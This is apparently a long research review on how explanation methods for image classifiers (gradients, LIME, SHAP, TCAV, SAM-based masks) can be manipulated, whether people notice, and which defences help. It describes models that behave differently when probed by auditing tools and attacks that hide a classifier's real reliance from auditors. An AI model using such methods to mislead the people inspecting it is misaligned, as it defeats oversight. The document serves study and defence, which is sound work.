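They then trained such models on three collections of small images, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Each manipulated model copied the original's outputs but gave explanations in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the explanations had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 with the target, where 1 means identical. The mean squared change in the outputs was around 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. One manipulated model could distort the explanations from three gradient-based methods at once.

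LIME and SHAP have a related weakness because they test the model on artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes a classifier that exploits this. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, the records that LIME generates differ visibly from the real ones. The classifier detects the difference and applies a biased rule to real records and a harmless one to artificial records, so the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule. A later paper, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), reports a defence that reduced the attack's effect on several datasets.

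The COMPAS records are a table, but a photograph with grey patches should also be easy to recognise as artificial. Suppose the company from the skin example combines its ruler-based model $f$ with a second model $\psi$ that relies on the lesion. The complete photograph goes to $f$, and every copy with a hidden mask goes to $\psi$. With $n$ masks, the Shapley value of mask $i$ becomes

$$\phi_i = \phi_i^{\psi} + \frac{f(x) - \psi(x)}{n},$$

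where $\phi_i^{\psi}$ is its value under $\psi$ alone. The complete photograph appears in only one term of each mask's average, and that term has a weight of $1/n$. If $f$ returns 0.90, $\psi$ returns 0.80 and there are ten masks, each mask's score differs by only 0.01 from a truthful explanation of the wrong model. The scores still add up to the prediction of $f$ minus the baseline.

In this deception the masks are accurate and the company has to install a manipulated model. An auditor who obtains that model could find the hidden switch. Manipulating the masks requires no second model, so an auditor who inspects the classifier would find nothing unusual.

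### Altering the examples that define a concept

The closest published parallel to editing stored masks is an attack on TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that estimates how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". The attack, described in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022), alters the pictures that define the concept but leaves the explained model and the images it classifies unchanged.

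TCAV first finds how the network represents stripes. In Brown and Kvinge's main experiment, the user supplies 40 pictures of striped textures and 50 random photographs. TCAV records the network's internal features for both groups at a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of features. The *concept vector* $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the features of the striped pictures.

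For each image $x$ that the network labels "zebra", TCAV calculates

$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(f_\ell(x)\bigr) \cdot v,$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ are the image's features at layer $\ell$ and $h$ turns those features into the network's output for "zebra". A positive value means that moving the features towards "striped" would raise that output. Brown and Kvinge used the average of $S$ over all these images as the concept's score.

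Their attack alters each striped picture so that its features move towards a chosen point $\mu$:

$$\min_{\delta_i}\; \bigl\|f_\ell(x_i + \delta_i) - \mu\bigr\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_u |\delta_{i,u}| \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

To make stripes seem unimportant, the attacker sets $\mu$ to the average features of 1,000 random photographs. To make one concept stand in for another, they use the average features of the other concept.

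An invented example with two features shows how the attack changes the concept vector. Suppose the random photographs have average features of (0, 0) and the striped pictures (1, 0), and both groups are equally spread out. The concept vector is then (1, 0). If the gradient for "zebra" is (0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.80. If the attack moves the average of the striped pictures to (0.2, 0.6), the concept vector, scaled to length 1, becomes about (0.32, 0.95), and the score falls to 0.35, even though the zebra photographs and the network haven't changed.

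In the real experiment, Brown and Kvinge repeated the test with 70 different sets of random photographs. The table shows the score of "striped" for "zebra" at four layers of the InceptionV1 network. The last column gives the range across seven versions of the attack, each computed for a different layer.

| Layer that TCAV examines | Original examples | Examples with random noise | Attacked examples |
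|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17–0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29–0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19–0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18–0.44 |

The attacker doesn't need to know which layer the user will examine, because attacks computed for one layer also worked on others. Noise alone had a small effect at three layers but a considerable one at mixed3b. The attack's effect also varied by layer. For example, the score of "scaly" for "green snake" hardly fell at one layer but fell sharply at another.

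Brown and Kvinge also made irrelevant concepts look important. After they altered pictures of corgis so that their features moved towards those of honeycombed textures, "corgi" appeared to matter for the class "honeycomb". The attack also worked with dumbbells and bubbly textures. Perturbations computed on InceptionV1 lowered the score of "striped" on two networks with different designs, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, at all but one of the layers tested. An attacker could therefore compute the perturbations on a substitute for the explained model, but would still need write access to the example pictures.

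Altering one set of concept examples can distort many later explanations, because users often store these sets centrally and reuse them. Altering the striped pictures affects every later explanation that uses them, while altering a zebra photograph changes only the explanation of that photograph. Each stored mask belongs to one image, so its errors don't spread to explanations of other images. HU-MCD could be more vulnerable because it learns its concepts from SAM's masks on training images, and errors in those masks could distort the explanations of many new images. Nobody appears to have tested this.

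### Concept regions and concept bottlenecks

A single concept vector can also be a poor description without an attack. Tigers and zebras both have stripes, but their features may lie in separate clusters that no flat boundary can separate from the features of lions and cows. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, therefore define a concept by a region. They measure how close an image's features $a$ lie to the $N$ examples with the concept, $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and to the $N$ without it, $q_1, \dots, q_N$:

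$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \kappa(a, p_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \kappa(a, q_j).$$

The function $\kappa$ is larger for features that are closer together. Where $\rho$ is positive, the examples with the concept outweigh those without it. In practice, a classifier trained on the same examples determines the region's boundary. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's images whose features fall inside the region.

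Crabbé and van der Schaar's method did well in their robustness test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This is the main evidence that not all concept explanations are easy to manipulate, but digits are much simpler than photographs. The method also still learns its region from examples, so the region would probably move if an attacker altered every example, as Brown and Kvinge did. If the attacker could alter only a few, the remaining clusters might keep most of the region in place.

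*Concept bottleneck models* build the explanation into the prediction. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present, such as "curved beak", and a second part predicts the label from these estimates alone. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated how far the estimates must move to change the label. If the second part is linear and the correct class leads a rival by a margin $m$, the smallest sufficient change has length

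$$\|\delta\| = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|},$$

where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the coefficients of the correct class and the rival.

For an undefended model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species, Sridhar reports a value of 0.46 for the change to the concept estimates. Each estimate ranges from 0 to 1, so this is less than switching one concept fully on or off. Another passage gives a vulnerability score that would imply about 0.26, so the exact size is uncertain. Neither figure shows how much the photograph itself would have to change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that concept bottlenecks made models more vulnerable to attacks through the concepts but less vulnerable to attacks on another internal representation.

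These studies attack the prediction, so they don't show whether an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same. In principle, an attacker could do this to Sridhar's model by raising some concept estimates and lowering others so that their effects cancel out. The model has 312 concepts and 15 classes, so at least 297 independent directions of change in the concept estimates leave all class scores the same. It is an open question whether a small change to a photograph can produce such a combination.

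### Has anyone demonstrated the complete attack?

A complete demonstration would make a small change to the image or the masks that leaves the masks nearly intact and the prediction unchanged but produces a false explanation the attacker chose in advance. No published work appears to do this, though a demonstration may exist under another name because research on segmentation, explanations and security uses different terms for similar attacks. The table shows how far the closest published attacks go.

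| Attack | What the attacker alters | Effect on the prediction | Does the attacker choose the explanation? | Does the explanation use masks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | The image | Almost none | Yes | No, it scores pixels |
| Pesce and colleagues | The image | Usually small | No | No, it scores pixels |
| Anders and colleagues | The explained model | Almost none | Yes | No, it scores pixels |
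| Brown and Kvinge | The concept examples | None | Yes, in the targeted version | No, it scores concepts |
| Regrouping columns for SHAP | The data in a table | Some explanations no longer match the decision | Partly, by lowering the rank of one feature | No, it scores columns |
| Steering SAM's masks | The image | Not measured | No explanation calculated | Masks only |

The separate results do not prove that the combination works. A perturbation that moves the border as intended may also change the prediction, and correcting the prediction may move the border back. Published attacks that steer SAM are also much less precise than the skin example requires.

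The case is much stronger for edited masks, because editing a mask cannot change the prediction. It is uncertain how often a small edit would reverse the order of the scores in a real network, though it would be surprising if this never happened. For an attack through the photograph alone, there isn't enough evidence for a confident answer either way.

### An experiment that would settle the question

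The researchers would need a classifier whose real reasons they know. They could digitally add rulers beside most malignant lesions in a set of training photographs, train a classifier on them, and confirm on new photographs that removing the ruler lowers the prediction. They would then select several hundred photographs in which the original explanation correctly ranks the ruler above the lesion. An attack on a photograph would count as successful only if it met all of these conditions together:

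- The probability of the predicted label changes by no more than 0.01.
- No pixel changes by more than 8/255.
- The number of masks stays the same, and every mask has an IoU of at least 0.90 with its original version.
- The lesion ranks above the ruler, including when the explainer runs again with new random samples.

The main result would be the share of photographs that meet every condition. Averaging each condition separately could be misleading, because an attack might preserve the masks in some photographs and change the explanation only in others. If the attack succeeded on 60 of 200 photographs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would be about 24 to 37 per cent.

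The researchers should test edited masks and altered photographs separately, with both SLIC and SAM. For altered photographs, they should also compare a system that gives the altered copy to both the classifier and the segmenter with one that gives it only to the segmenter. The explainer should use a fixed replacement colour to keep the baseline constant.

Three comparisons would show whether the attack itself causes the effect. Running the explainer repeatedly on the original masks would measure how often the order reverses by chance. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack would test the sensitivity that Ghorbani et al. and Pesce et al. observed. Shifting borders at random, while moving the same number of pixels, would show whether the attacker's choice of pixels matters.

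The researchers would also have to check that the new explanation is false. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient explanation can be correct for both the original and the altered image, because the network responds differently to the two. Covering the ruler in the altered photograph would test this. If the prediction falls as much as it did in the original, the classifier still relies on the ruler and the new explanation is misleading. If the prediction hardly falls, the perturbation has changed what the classifier relies on, and the new explanation may be right.

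Finally, the researchers should calculate the explanation for every combination of photograph and masks. The invented numbers below are the ruler's score minus the lesion's.

| | Original masks | Masks from the altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| Altered photograph | 0.08 | −0.20 |

Here, replacing only the masks reverses the order, while replacing only the photograph hardly changes the scores, so the attack works through the segmenter. If the altered photograph with the original masks had given −0.18, the perturbation would have changed the explanation mainly through the classifier.

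## Would a person looking at the explanation notice?

A person would probably notice a mask that covers half the picture by mistake, and probably miss a border that has moved by one pixel. There is little direct evidence about errors between these extremes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies of incorrect explanations have measured people's trust. Others have measured decisions or understanding. Such studies can show that a false explanation misled people, but not whether they suspected it was wrong.

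### Nothing to compare it with

The software normally shows a user one explanation for each prediction, without the original masks to compare it with. In the skin photograph, the shift of 40 pixels moved the lesion above the ruler in the ranking, but either ranking looks plausible on its own. How much the missing comparison lowers the chance of detection is conjecture.

The outline can hide the change. Suppose the 40 pixels form a strip one pixel wide, and the software draws a line three pixels wide centred on the border, covering 1.5 pixels on each side. If the border moves by one pixel, the line covers the whole strip both before and after the move, so the viewer can't see which region the strip belongs to. Zooming in helps only if the software keeps the line thin while enlarging the picture.

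Shading the regions instead of outlining them would show the strip as a pale fringe of ruler along the dark lesion. Viewers could easily mistake this for ordinary imprecision and overlook it, but that is a conjecture. The line width here is invented.

### Regions missing from the display

Many displays show only the top regions. EAC, the SAM-based explainer, blanks out every concept outside the set it selects. If software showed only the top mask of the skin photograph, the viewer would see just the ruler when the original masks were used and just the lesion when the manipulated ones were. A full list of scores for the manipulated masks would still show 0.30 for the ruler and 0.50 for the lesion, which might worry a careful doctor.

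Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the effect of an omission, though with written rules instead of images. They built a model out of readable if-then rules that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The participants were 41 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. Some saw the model itself. The others saw one of three explanations, also written as rules, which matched the model's predictions in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Each participant said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

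| What the participant saw | Participants who trusted the model (%) |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1 |
| An explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10 |
| An explanation with none of these | 70 |
| An explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88 |

Each group had about ten people, so one answer changes a percentage by roughly ten points, but the gap is too large to depend on one or two answers. Participants' reasons also mostly concerned the presence or absence of race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned participants that the explanations showed only correlations.

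The participants could not have discovered the omission from the rules alone. Someone looking at a photograph may have a better chance, because the ruler remains visible unless the display blanks it out, and they might wonder why it has no score, though this is untested.

### Tidy outlines and wrong names

A concept mask that follows an object is easier to read than a patchwork of superpixels. Sun and colleagues measured this appeal in a user study that compared EAC with seven other methods on 100 images each from ImageNet and COCO. For each image, three of six graduate students in relevant fields saw the eight explanations in shuffled order, and each picked the one they found most understandable. At least two of the three agreed on 184 of the 200 images, and the majority chose EAC for 137 of those, while DeepLIFT came second with 13.

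Each student judged 100 images in about 45 minutes, or 27 seconds per set of eight explanations. That is enough time to form a preference but very little time to check an explanation. The students didn't have to look for errors, so the study provides no detection rate.

In one of the published examples, EAC outlines a train while the other methods highlight fragments or the whole picture. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that EAC is faithful as well as understandable. But a classifier might recognise trains by the rails, and a neat outline of the train would not reveal that. The study, which had only six participants, supports the claim that people prefer tidy outlines. The idea that tidy outlines also make people more willing to believe the scores is a conjecture.

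A mask can have a good outline but the wrong name. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAFE, a collection of 2,146 edited photographs, to test for this. Each edit keeps an object's shape but changes its surface, surroundings or material. One gave a suitcase a giraffe's pattern, another placed a teddy bear in the snow, and a third turned a dove into crystal. Liang and colleagues then prompted segmentation models with "giraffe", "polar bear" and "living dove", for which the correct response is no mask. The table shows how often the models returned one anyway.

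| Model | Misleading surface (%) | Misleading surroundings (%) | Changed material (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 |
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |

SAM 3's overall false-mask rate was 21.2 per cent, of which 20.5 percentage points came from masks on the edited object. Liang and colleagues counted a mask as on the object if its IoU with the object was at least 0.3. This is a loose standard, so the figure alone does not show that the outlines were precise. Adding a language model to check the masks reduced the overall rate to 13.5 per cent.

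An explainer built on such a model could therefore label a well-drawn outline of a crystal dove "living dove" and give it a high score. CAFE involves no attacker, though, and doesn't test whether people notice the wrong name. Someone who looked for these errors would probably find most of them, because Liang and colleagues kept an image only if at least two of three human reviewers judged the edit reliable and its meaning valid.

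### Manipulated scores

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin manipulated attribution scores directly and measured the effect on people's decisions. In one of their four tasks, participants saw a short profile of a person, an AI recommendation, and a score for each feature, then decided whether that person earned more than $50,000. The other three tasks were predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in texts, and detecting toxicity in texts.

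Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people and trained small neural networks to predict how people respond to a recommendation and its explanation. They then adjusted the explanation's scores until a network predicted a biased decision, such as a low income for a woman. The adjusted scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so they did not openly contradict it. The method required no access to the AI model.

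In the experiment, 310 people saw manipulated scores and 603 saw scores from LIME or SHAP. The manipulation made decisions significantly more unfair on one of two measures in three of the four tasks. But participants' ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly on any quality tested, including transparency, usefulness and trust.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. They inferred this from the ratings and did not ask participants whether something seemed wrong. A participant could have had doubts and still given an average rating, particularly with no unmanipulated explanation of the same case for comparison. The result is also limited to tables and text.

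### Highlights in the wrong place

Baer and colleagues tested something closer to a moved border, although they used curves instead of photographs. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves of 200 points. The class depended on whether a 30-point stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight marked this stretch, but for three of the four groups they shifted the highlight to cover only part of it, without changing the highlight's general appearance. Each participant practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then classified 20 more without feedback.

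If two stretches of equal length share a fraction $q$ of that length, their IoU is $q/(2-q)$. The table uses this formula to compare the shifts with those in an attack on masks.

| Highlight on the correct stretch (%) | IoU with the correct stretch | Correct predictions (%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 0.74 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
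| 70 | 0.54 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 0.38 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

The two groups with the largest shifts did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even so, 40 and 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of the group with correct highlights. In the groups with shifted highlights, people's ratings of the explanations mostly had little connection with how well they predicted. A user's sense of understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether a highlight is misplaced. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups was inconclusive.

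These shifts are much larger than the one in the skin photograph, where the lesion's new mask had an IoU of 0.95 with the original. But Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. On a photograph, a highlight with an IoU of 0.54 would miss much of its object, and many people would probably notice.

Wrong explanations can also mislead people who can check them against a picture. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) gave 136 participants correct and incorrect explanations while they identified bird species with an AI's help. According to Baer and colleagues, the incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 participants, reports that incorrect explanations led people to adopt flawed reasoning and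 perform worse when working with the AI. Both studies measured performance, so neither shows how many participants recognised that an explanation was wrong.

### Reasons why people might notice

People do react to some faulty explanations. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which nonsensical or low-quality explanations reduced trust, but also studies in which incorrect explanations increased trust. Masks that cut across every object would look nonsensical to most viewers. They might blame a malfunction rather than an attacker, but they would be less likely to rely on the explanation.

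Contradictions can also make people more suspicious. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations disagreed. An explanation that outlines a ruler and labels it "lesion" contains that kind of disagreement. However, the same research found that misleading visual cues are often more persuasive than errors in text, which is a concern for explanations that consist mainly of pictures.

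Explanations that point to specific evidence may be easier to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which explanations that extracted relevant evidence did not increase people's reliance on incorrect advice, compared with no explanation. Focusing on evidence may have made flaws easier to spot, but the paper also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. A segmentation-based explanation points to part of a picture, which the viewer can inspect, but an attacker who controls the masks controls which parts the viewer sees.

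In many situations, a wrong prediction is the best clue that something is amiss. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people could to some extent tell when an AI was wrong, and that adding an explanation did not significantly change this. When the prediction is correct, an attack on the masks leaves no such clue. For example, a doctor who sees a malignant lesion classified correctly, with a medically sensible explanation, has little reason to investigate.

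Expertise should help people notice visible errors. A dermatologist knows roughly where a lesion ends and would probably reject a mask that leaves out half of it. But the edge of a lesion can be blurred, and a shift of one pixel may be smaller than the difference between two experts' outlines. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, law students knew which features a bail model should not use, and the explanations misled them by leaving those features out.

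A person who can ask further questions has a better chance of noticing manipulation. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result suggests that the fixed display was part of the problem. For images, the equivalent would be software that lets the user redraw a mask and see the new score.

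Repeated viewing could also expose a manipulation. If each of 100 manipulated explanations had an independent 3 per cent chance of striking an auditor as odd, the chance that at least one did would be 95 per cent. But a single odd border looks like an ordinary segmentation error, so the auditor would have to notice a pattern, such as rulers that always lose pixels on the side facing the lesion. Experience alone may not be enough. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the groups with shifted highlights predicted at about chance level on average during 20 practice curves, even though they saw the correct answer each time.

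### The easiest and hardest changes to see

The table ranks the attacker's aims from easiest to hardest to notice. The ranking is a judgement based on the size of the visible change and on related experiments, because no experiment compared these aims directly.

| Aim | What might give it away | Likely visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Make explanations useless | Masks that ignore the objects in the picture | High |
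| Attach the wrong name | A name that doesn't fit a familiar object | High if the display shows names, lower for ambiguous objects |
| Merge two regions | One large mask over different things | Moderate, since viewers may accept it as a coarse explanation |
| Split a region | Lines across a single object | Moderate if the display outlines every mask, low if it shows only the top ones |
| Hide or inflate a region by moving a border | A narrow strip on the wrong side of a border | Very low |

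Suppressing a region's whole mask is easier to notice than moving its border, but only if the user asks for that region by name.

A reviewer would not reliably notice a one-pixel shift in a mask's border, even if the display outlined every mask and listed every score, because the old and new borders can look equally reasonable. To find the shift, the reviewer needs another set of masks for comparison or a way to test how the scores change when the border moves.

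## Can segmenters and explainers be made harder to manipulate?

People are unlikely to notice a border that has moved by one pixel, so it would be better not to rely on them to catch it. Developers can try to keep the border from moving by making the segmenter more resistant to altered photographs, or try to keep a moved border from changing the explanation by making the explainer less dependent on any single segmentation. Some of these defences have partly worked, but the experiments measured only masks or explanations that score pixels. None measured attribution scores calculated from masks.

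### Training a segmenter on attacked images

In *adversarial training*, a model learns from altered images paired with the correct answers. Training all of SAM this way takes a lot of computation and can make the model forget what it knew. *Robust SAM* therefore changes only 512 of the model's roughly 94 million parameters. It rewrites the weights of the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's image encoder as

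$$W = \sum_i p_i\, u_i v_i^{T},$$

where each pair $u_i, v_i$ describes a pattern and the singular value $p_i$ sets its strength. Training adjusts the strengths and leaves the patterns alone.

The researchers tuned SAM on VOC photographs attacked with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the average IoU with the correct masks on photographs from another collection, COCO.

| Test | Original SAM (%) | Tuned SAM (%) |
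|---|---|---|
| Attack designed for point prompts | 26.9 | 47.1 |
| Attack designed for box prompts | 11.7 | 37.2 |
| Attack designed for both | 5.9 | 29.6 |
| No attack, point prompts | 38.1 | 54.8 |
| No attack, box prompts | 78.8 | 64.2 |

The tuned model resists all three attacks better, but most of its masks are still poor. It also loses accuracy on unaltered photographs when given box prompts. On SA-1B, SAM's original training collection, its average IoU fell from 0.94 to 0.74. In the invented skin photograph, the manipulated lesion mask had an IoU of 0.95 with the original, so a defence that lowers accuracy as much as this tuning did could distort an explanation more than the attack would.

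An informed attacker would compute a new perturbation on the tuned model, but *Robust SAM* reports no such test. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of tuning on SAM 2 against their own white-box attack, which makes the model lose track of an object in a video. The attack lowered tracking quality from 0.836 to 0.420 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning raised quality under attack to 0.515, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Adding a second defence, which gives less weight to uncertain memories of earlier frames, raised it only to 0.532.

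### Defences tried on SAM 3

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against their universal perturbation for still images. *Prompt ensembling* sends SAM 3 four versions of each phrase, such as "ruler", "a photo of ruler", "all ruler" and "the visible ruler". It merges the results and keeps a mask only if its average score is high enough. *Head fine-tuning* uses both clean and attacked images to retrain the parts of SAM 3 that find objects and estimate whether a concept is present, but leaves the image encoder unchanged. The table shows mask AP, where higher is better.

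| Defence | No attack | Original attack | Attack retrained against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | – |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.55 | 2.03 | – |
| Head fine-tuning | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

Prompt ensembling makes the attack's absolute effect on SAM 3's performance smaller, but only because SAM 3 with ensembling already misses most objects in clean images. Under attack, SAM 3 does worse with this defence than without it.

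Head fine-tuning preserves accuracy on clean images but recovers only about 2 points under the original attack. The attack retrained to defeat this defence did less damage than the original. An attacker can use whichever pattern works better, so the 20.84 under the original attack is the more relevant figure, and a better-optimised attack might lower it further. One likely reason for the weak recovery is that Wang and colleagues' attack relies heavily on disturbing the image features, and the fine-tuning leaves the encoder that produces those features unchanged.

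They also tried a video filter that rejects objects whose masks or scores change abruptly between frames. After an attack on the first frame, mask AP on the later frames was 43.45 without the filter and 28.90 with it. The filter reduced the drop caused by the attack but discarded many correct masks.

Zhou and colleagues tested their own SAM 3 attack against image preprocessing and *pruning*, which removes some of a model's weights. The preprocessing added simulated splashes or changed the colour saturation to try to disrupt the perturbation. At the strongest settings, the average IoU on clean images fell from about 70 to 40 per cent, while on attacked images it never rose above 15 per cent. Pruning up to 60 per cent of the weights reduced the IoU on clean images to below 5 per cent and didn't help on attacked ones.

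### Voting over noisy copies

All of these defences might fail against a stronger attack. *Randomized smoothing* instead gives a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted it from classifiers to segmenters that label every pixel, for example as "road" or "car".

The method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and segments them all. For each pixel, it finds the most common label in an initial batch of copies, then uses a separate batch to test whether that label's true probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half. It certifies the label if the test passes and otherwise leaves the pixel unlabeled.

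For a certified pixel, the most common label cannot change as long as the total change to the image stays below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all brightness values. A defender can use the guarantee without the original photograph, because a pixel certified in the altered photograph has the same most common label in the original, provided that the two differ by less than $R$.

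Fischer and colleagues had to solve two problems that don't arise with a single label. If the method required every pixel to be stable, one unstable pixel would ruin the result for the whole image, so they let the method abstain on individual pixels. Testing thousands of pixels also produces errors by chance. With 10,000 pixels and an error probability of up to 0.001 for each, we would expect up to ten false certificates.

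The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of pixels. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.75, the method makes 100 noisy copies, and the chance of any false certificate in the image must stay below 0.001. After the correction, a pixel with 98 votes for "ruler" passes, but the method abstains on one with 90 votes, which would pass if it were the only pixel. Making more copies would reduce these unnecessary abstentions, but the segmenter would have to run more times.

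The method certified the correct label for up to 88 per cent of pixels in Cityscapes street scenes and up to 55 per cent in the more varied photographs of Pascal Context.

The guarantee covers much smaller changes than the attacks on SAM make. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $\tau$ is 0.75, then $R$ is about 0.17. In a greyscale version of the skin photograph, with 100 by 100 pixels and brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 makes a total change of 3.14, almost 19 times $R$. Changing only the 40 pixels between the ruler and the lesion by that much gives a total of 0.20, which is still more than $R$. Stronger noise increases $R$, but it also makes the copies harder to segment, which usually leads to more abstentions.

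Superpixels pose another difficulty because superpixel 12 in one noisy copy of an image may not correspond to superpixel 12 in the next. SAM's masks would be easier to certify, since for a fixed prompt every pixel is either inside or outside the mask. Both points are inferences from the method.

### Uncertain pixels at the border

Fischer and colleagues observe that their method abstains where different classes meet, which is also where an attacker would want to move pixels from one segment to another. The explainer still has to assign those pixels to some segment, and if the software assigns them to the nearest mask, the protection is lost.

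A safer option is to give uncertain pixels their own mask. In the skin example, where the explained model is linear, the 40 border pixels contribute 0.15. If the method abstains on exactly those pixels, the scores are 0.30 for the rest of the ruler, 0.35 for the lesion, 0.15 for the uncertain strip and 0.20 for the surrounding skin. If every pixel contribution is positive, the software could report that the ruler's score lies between 0.30 and 0.45 and the lesion's between 0.35 and 0.50. The attacker cannot produce a confident false ranking this way, but the auditor can no longer tell that the ruler matters most. An attacker who only wants to create doubt could add noise around the border to increase the number of abstentions.

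*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) reduces abstentions by using broader labels. If the votes for a pixel are split between "car" and "truck", the method can certify it as "vehicle". It decides how broad the label should be by comparing the votes for the two leading labels in a separate set of noisy copies. The closer the votes, the broader the category it chooses. On four datasets, it abstained less often than Fischer and colleagues' method and gave more certified information, even after a deduction for vague labels.

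Certifying a broader label for a pixel helps when that label still answers the user's question. Certifying a pixel as "ruler or lesion" doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which of the two influenced the classifier.

### Making explainers more stable

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same voting method to certify explanations. Other defences for explainers are meant to reduce the effect of an attack but don't guarantee that they will.

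To make gradient explanations harder to manipulate, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with the smoother function

$$\text{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so the function bends more gently when $\beta$ is smaller. Rieger and Hansen (2020) object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* that an explanation computed from the smoothed network describes a different network from the one that made the prediction. Using the smoothed network for both prediction and explanation would avoid this, but the provider would have to replace the working classifier.

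Rieger and Hansen instead average several explainers. They rescale each explanation so that its pixel scores sum to 1, then take the mean. If $E_1, \dots, E_J$ are the explanations, $\bar E$ is their mean and $\hat E$ is a hypothetical true explanation, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat E\|^2 = \|\bar E - \hat E\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar E\|^2.$$

The left side is the average error of the individual explainers. The last term measures how much they disagree, and the mean's error is lower than the average error by exactly that amount. The mean therefore has a lower error than the typical explainer, though not necessarily a lower error than the best one.

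They tested an average of three explainers on 100 images with the network VGG-16. The attacker knew the network and exactly how the explainers were combined, and tried to make the explanation match that of another image. On average, the combined explanation ended up further from the target than the explanations from single explainers did. In another test, attacks optimised for one explainer often transferred poorly to a different one, so it could also help if the defender chose an explainer at random after receiving the image.

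Averaging segmentation-based explanations helps only if the explainers make different errors. LIME and Kernel SHAP make the same errors when they use the same manipulated masks. With a linear model and a fixed replacement colour, apart from sampling noise, both assign 0.30 to the ruler and 0.50 to the lesion, so their average does too.

Anders and colleagues designed a defence against providers who alter the explained model. It removes from the explanation all directions in which real data do not vary, because those are the directions such a provider manipulates. In their loan example, the honest coefficients for gender, income and taxes are (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the manipulated ones are (0.9, 400.1, −1,000). Because taxes are always 40 per cent of income, no two real applicants differ in the direction (0, 0.4, −1). Removing that direction turns both sets of coefficients into about (0.90, 0.09,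 0.03), which makes gender the most important feature again.

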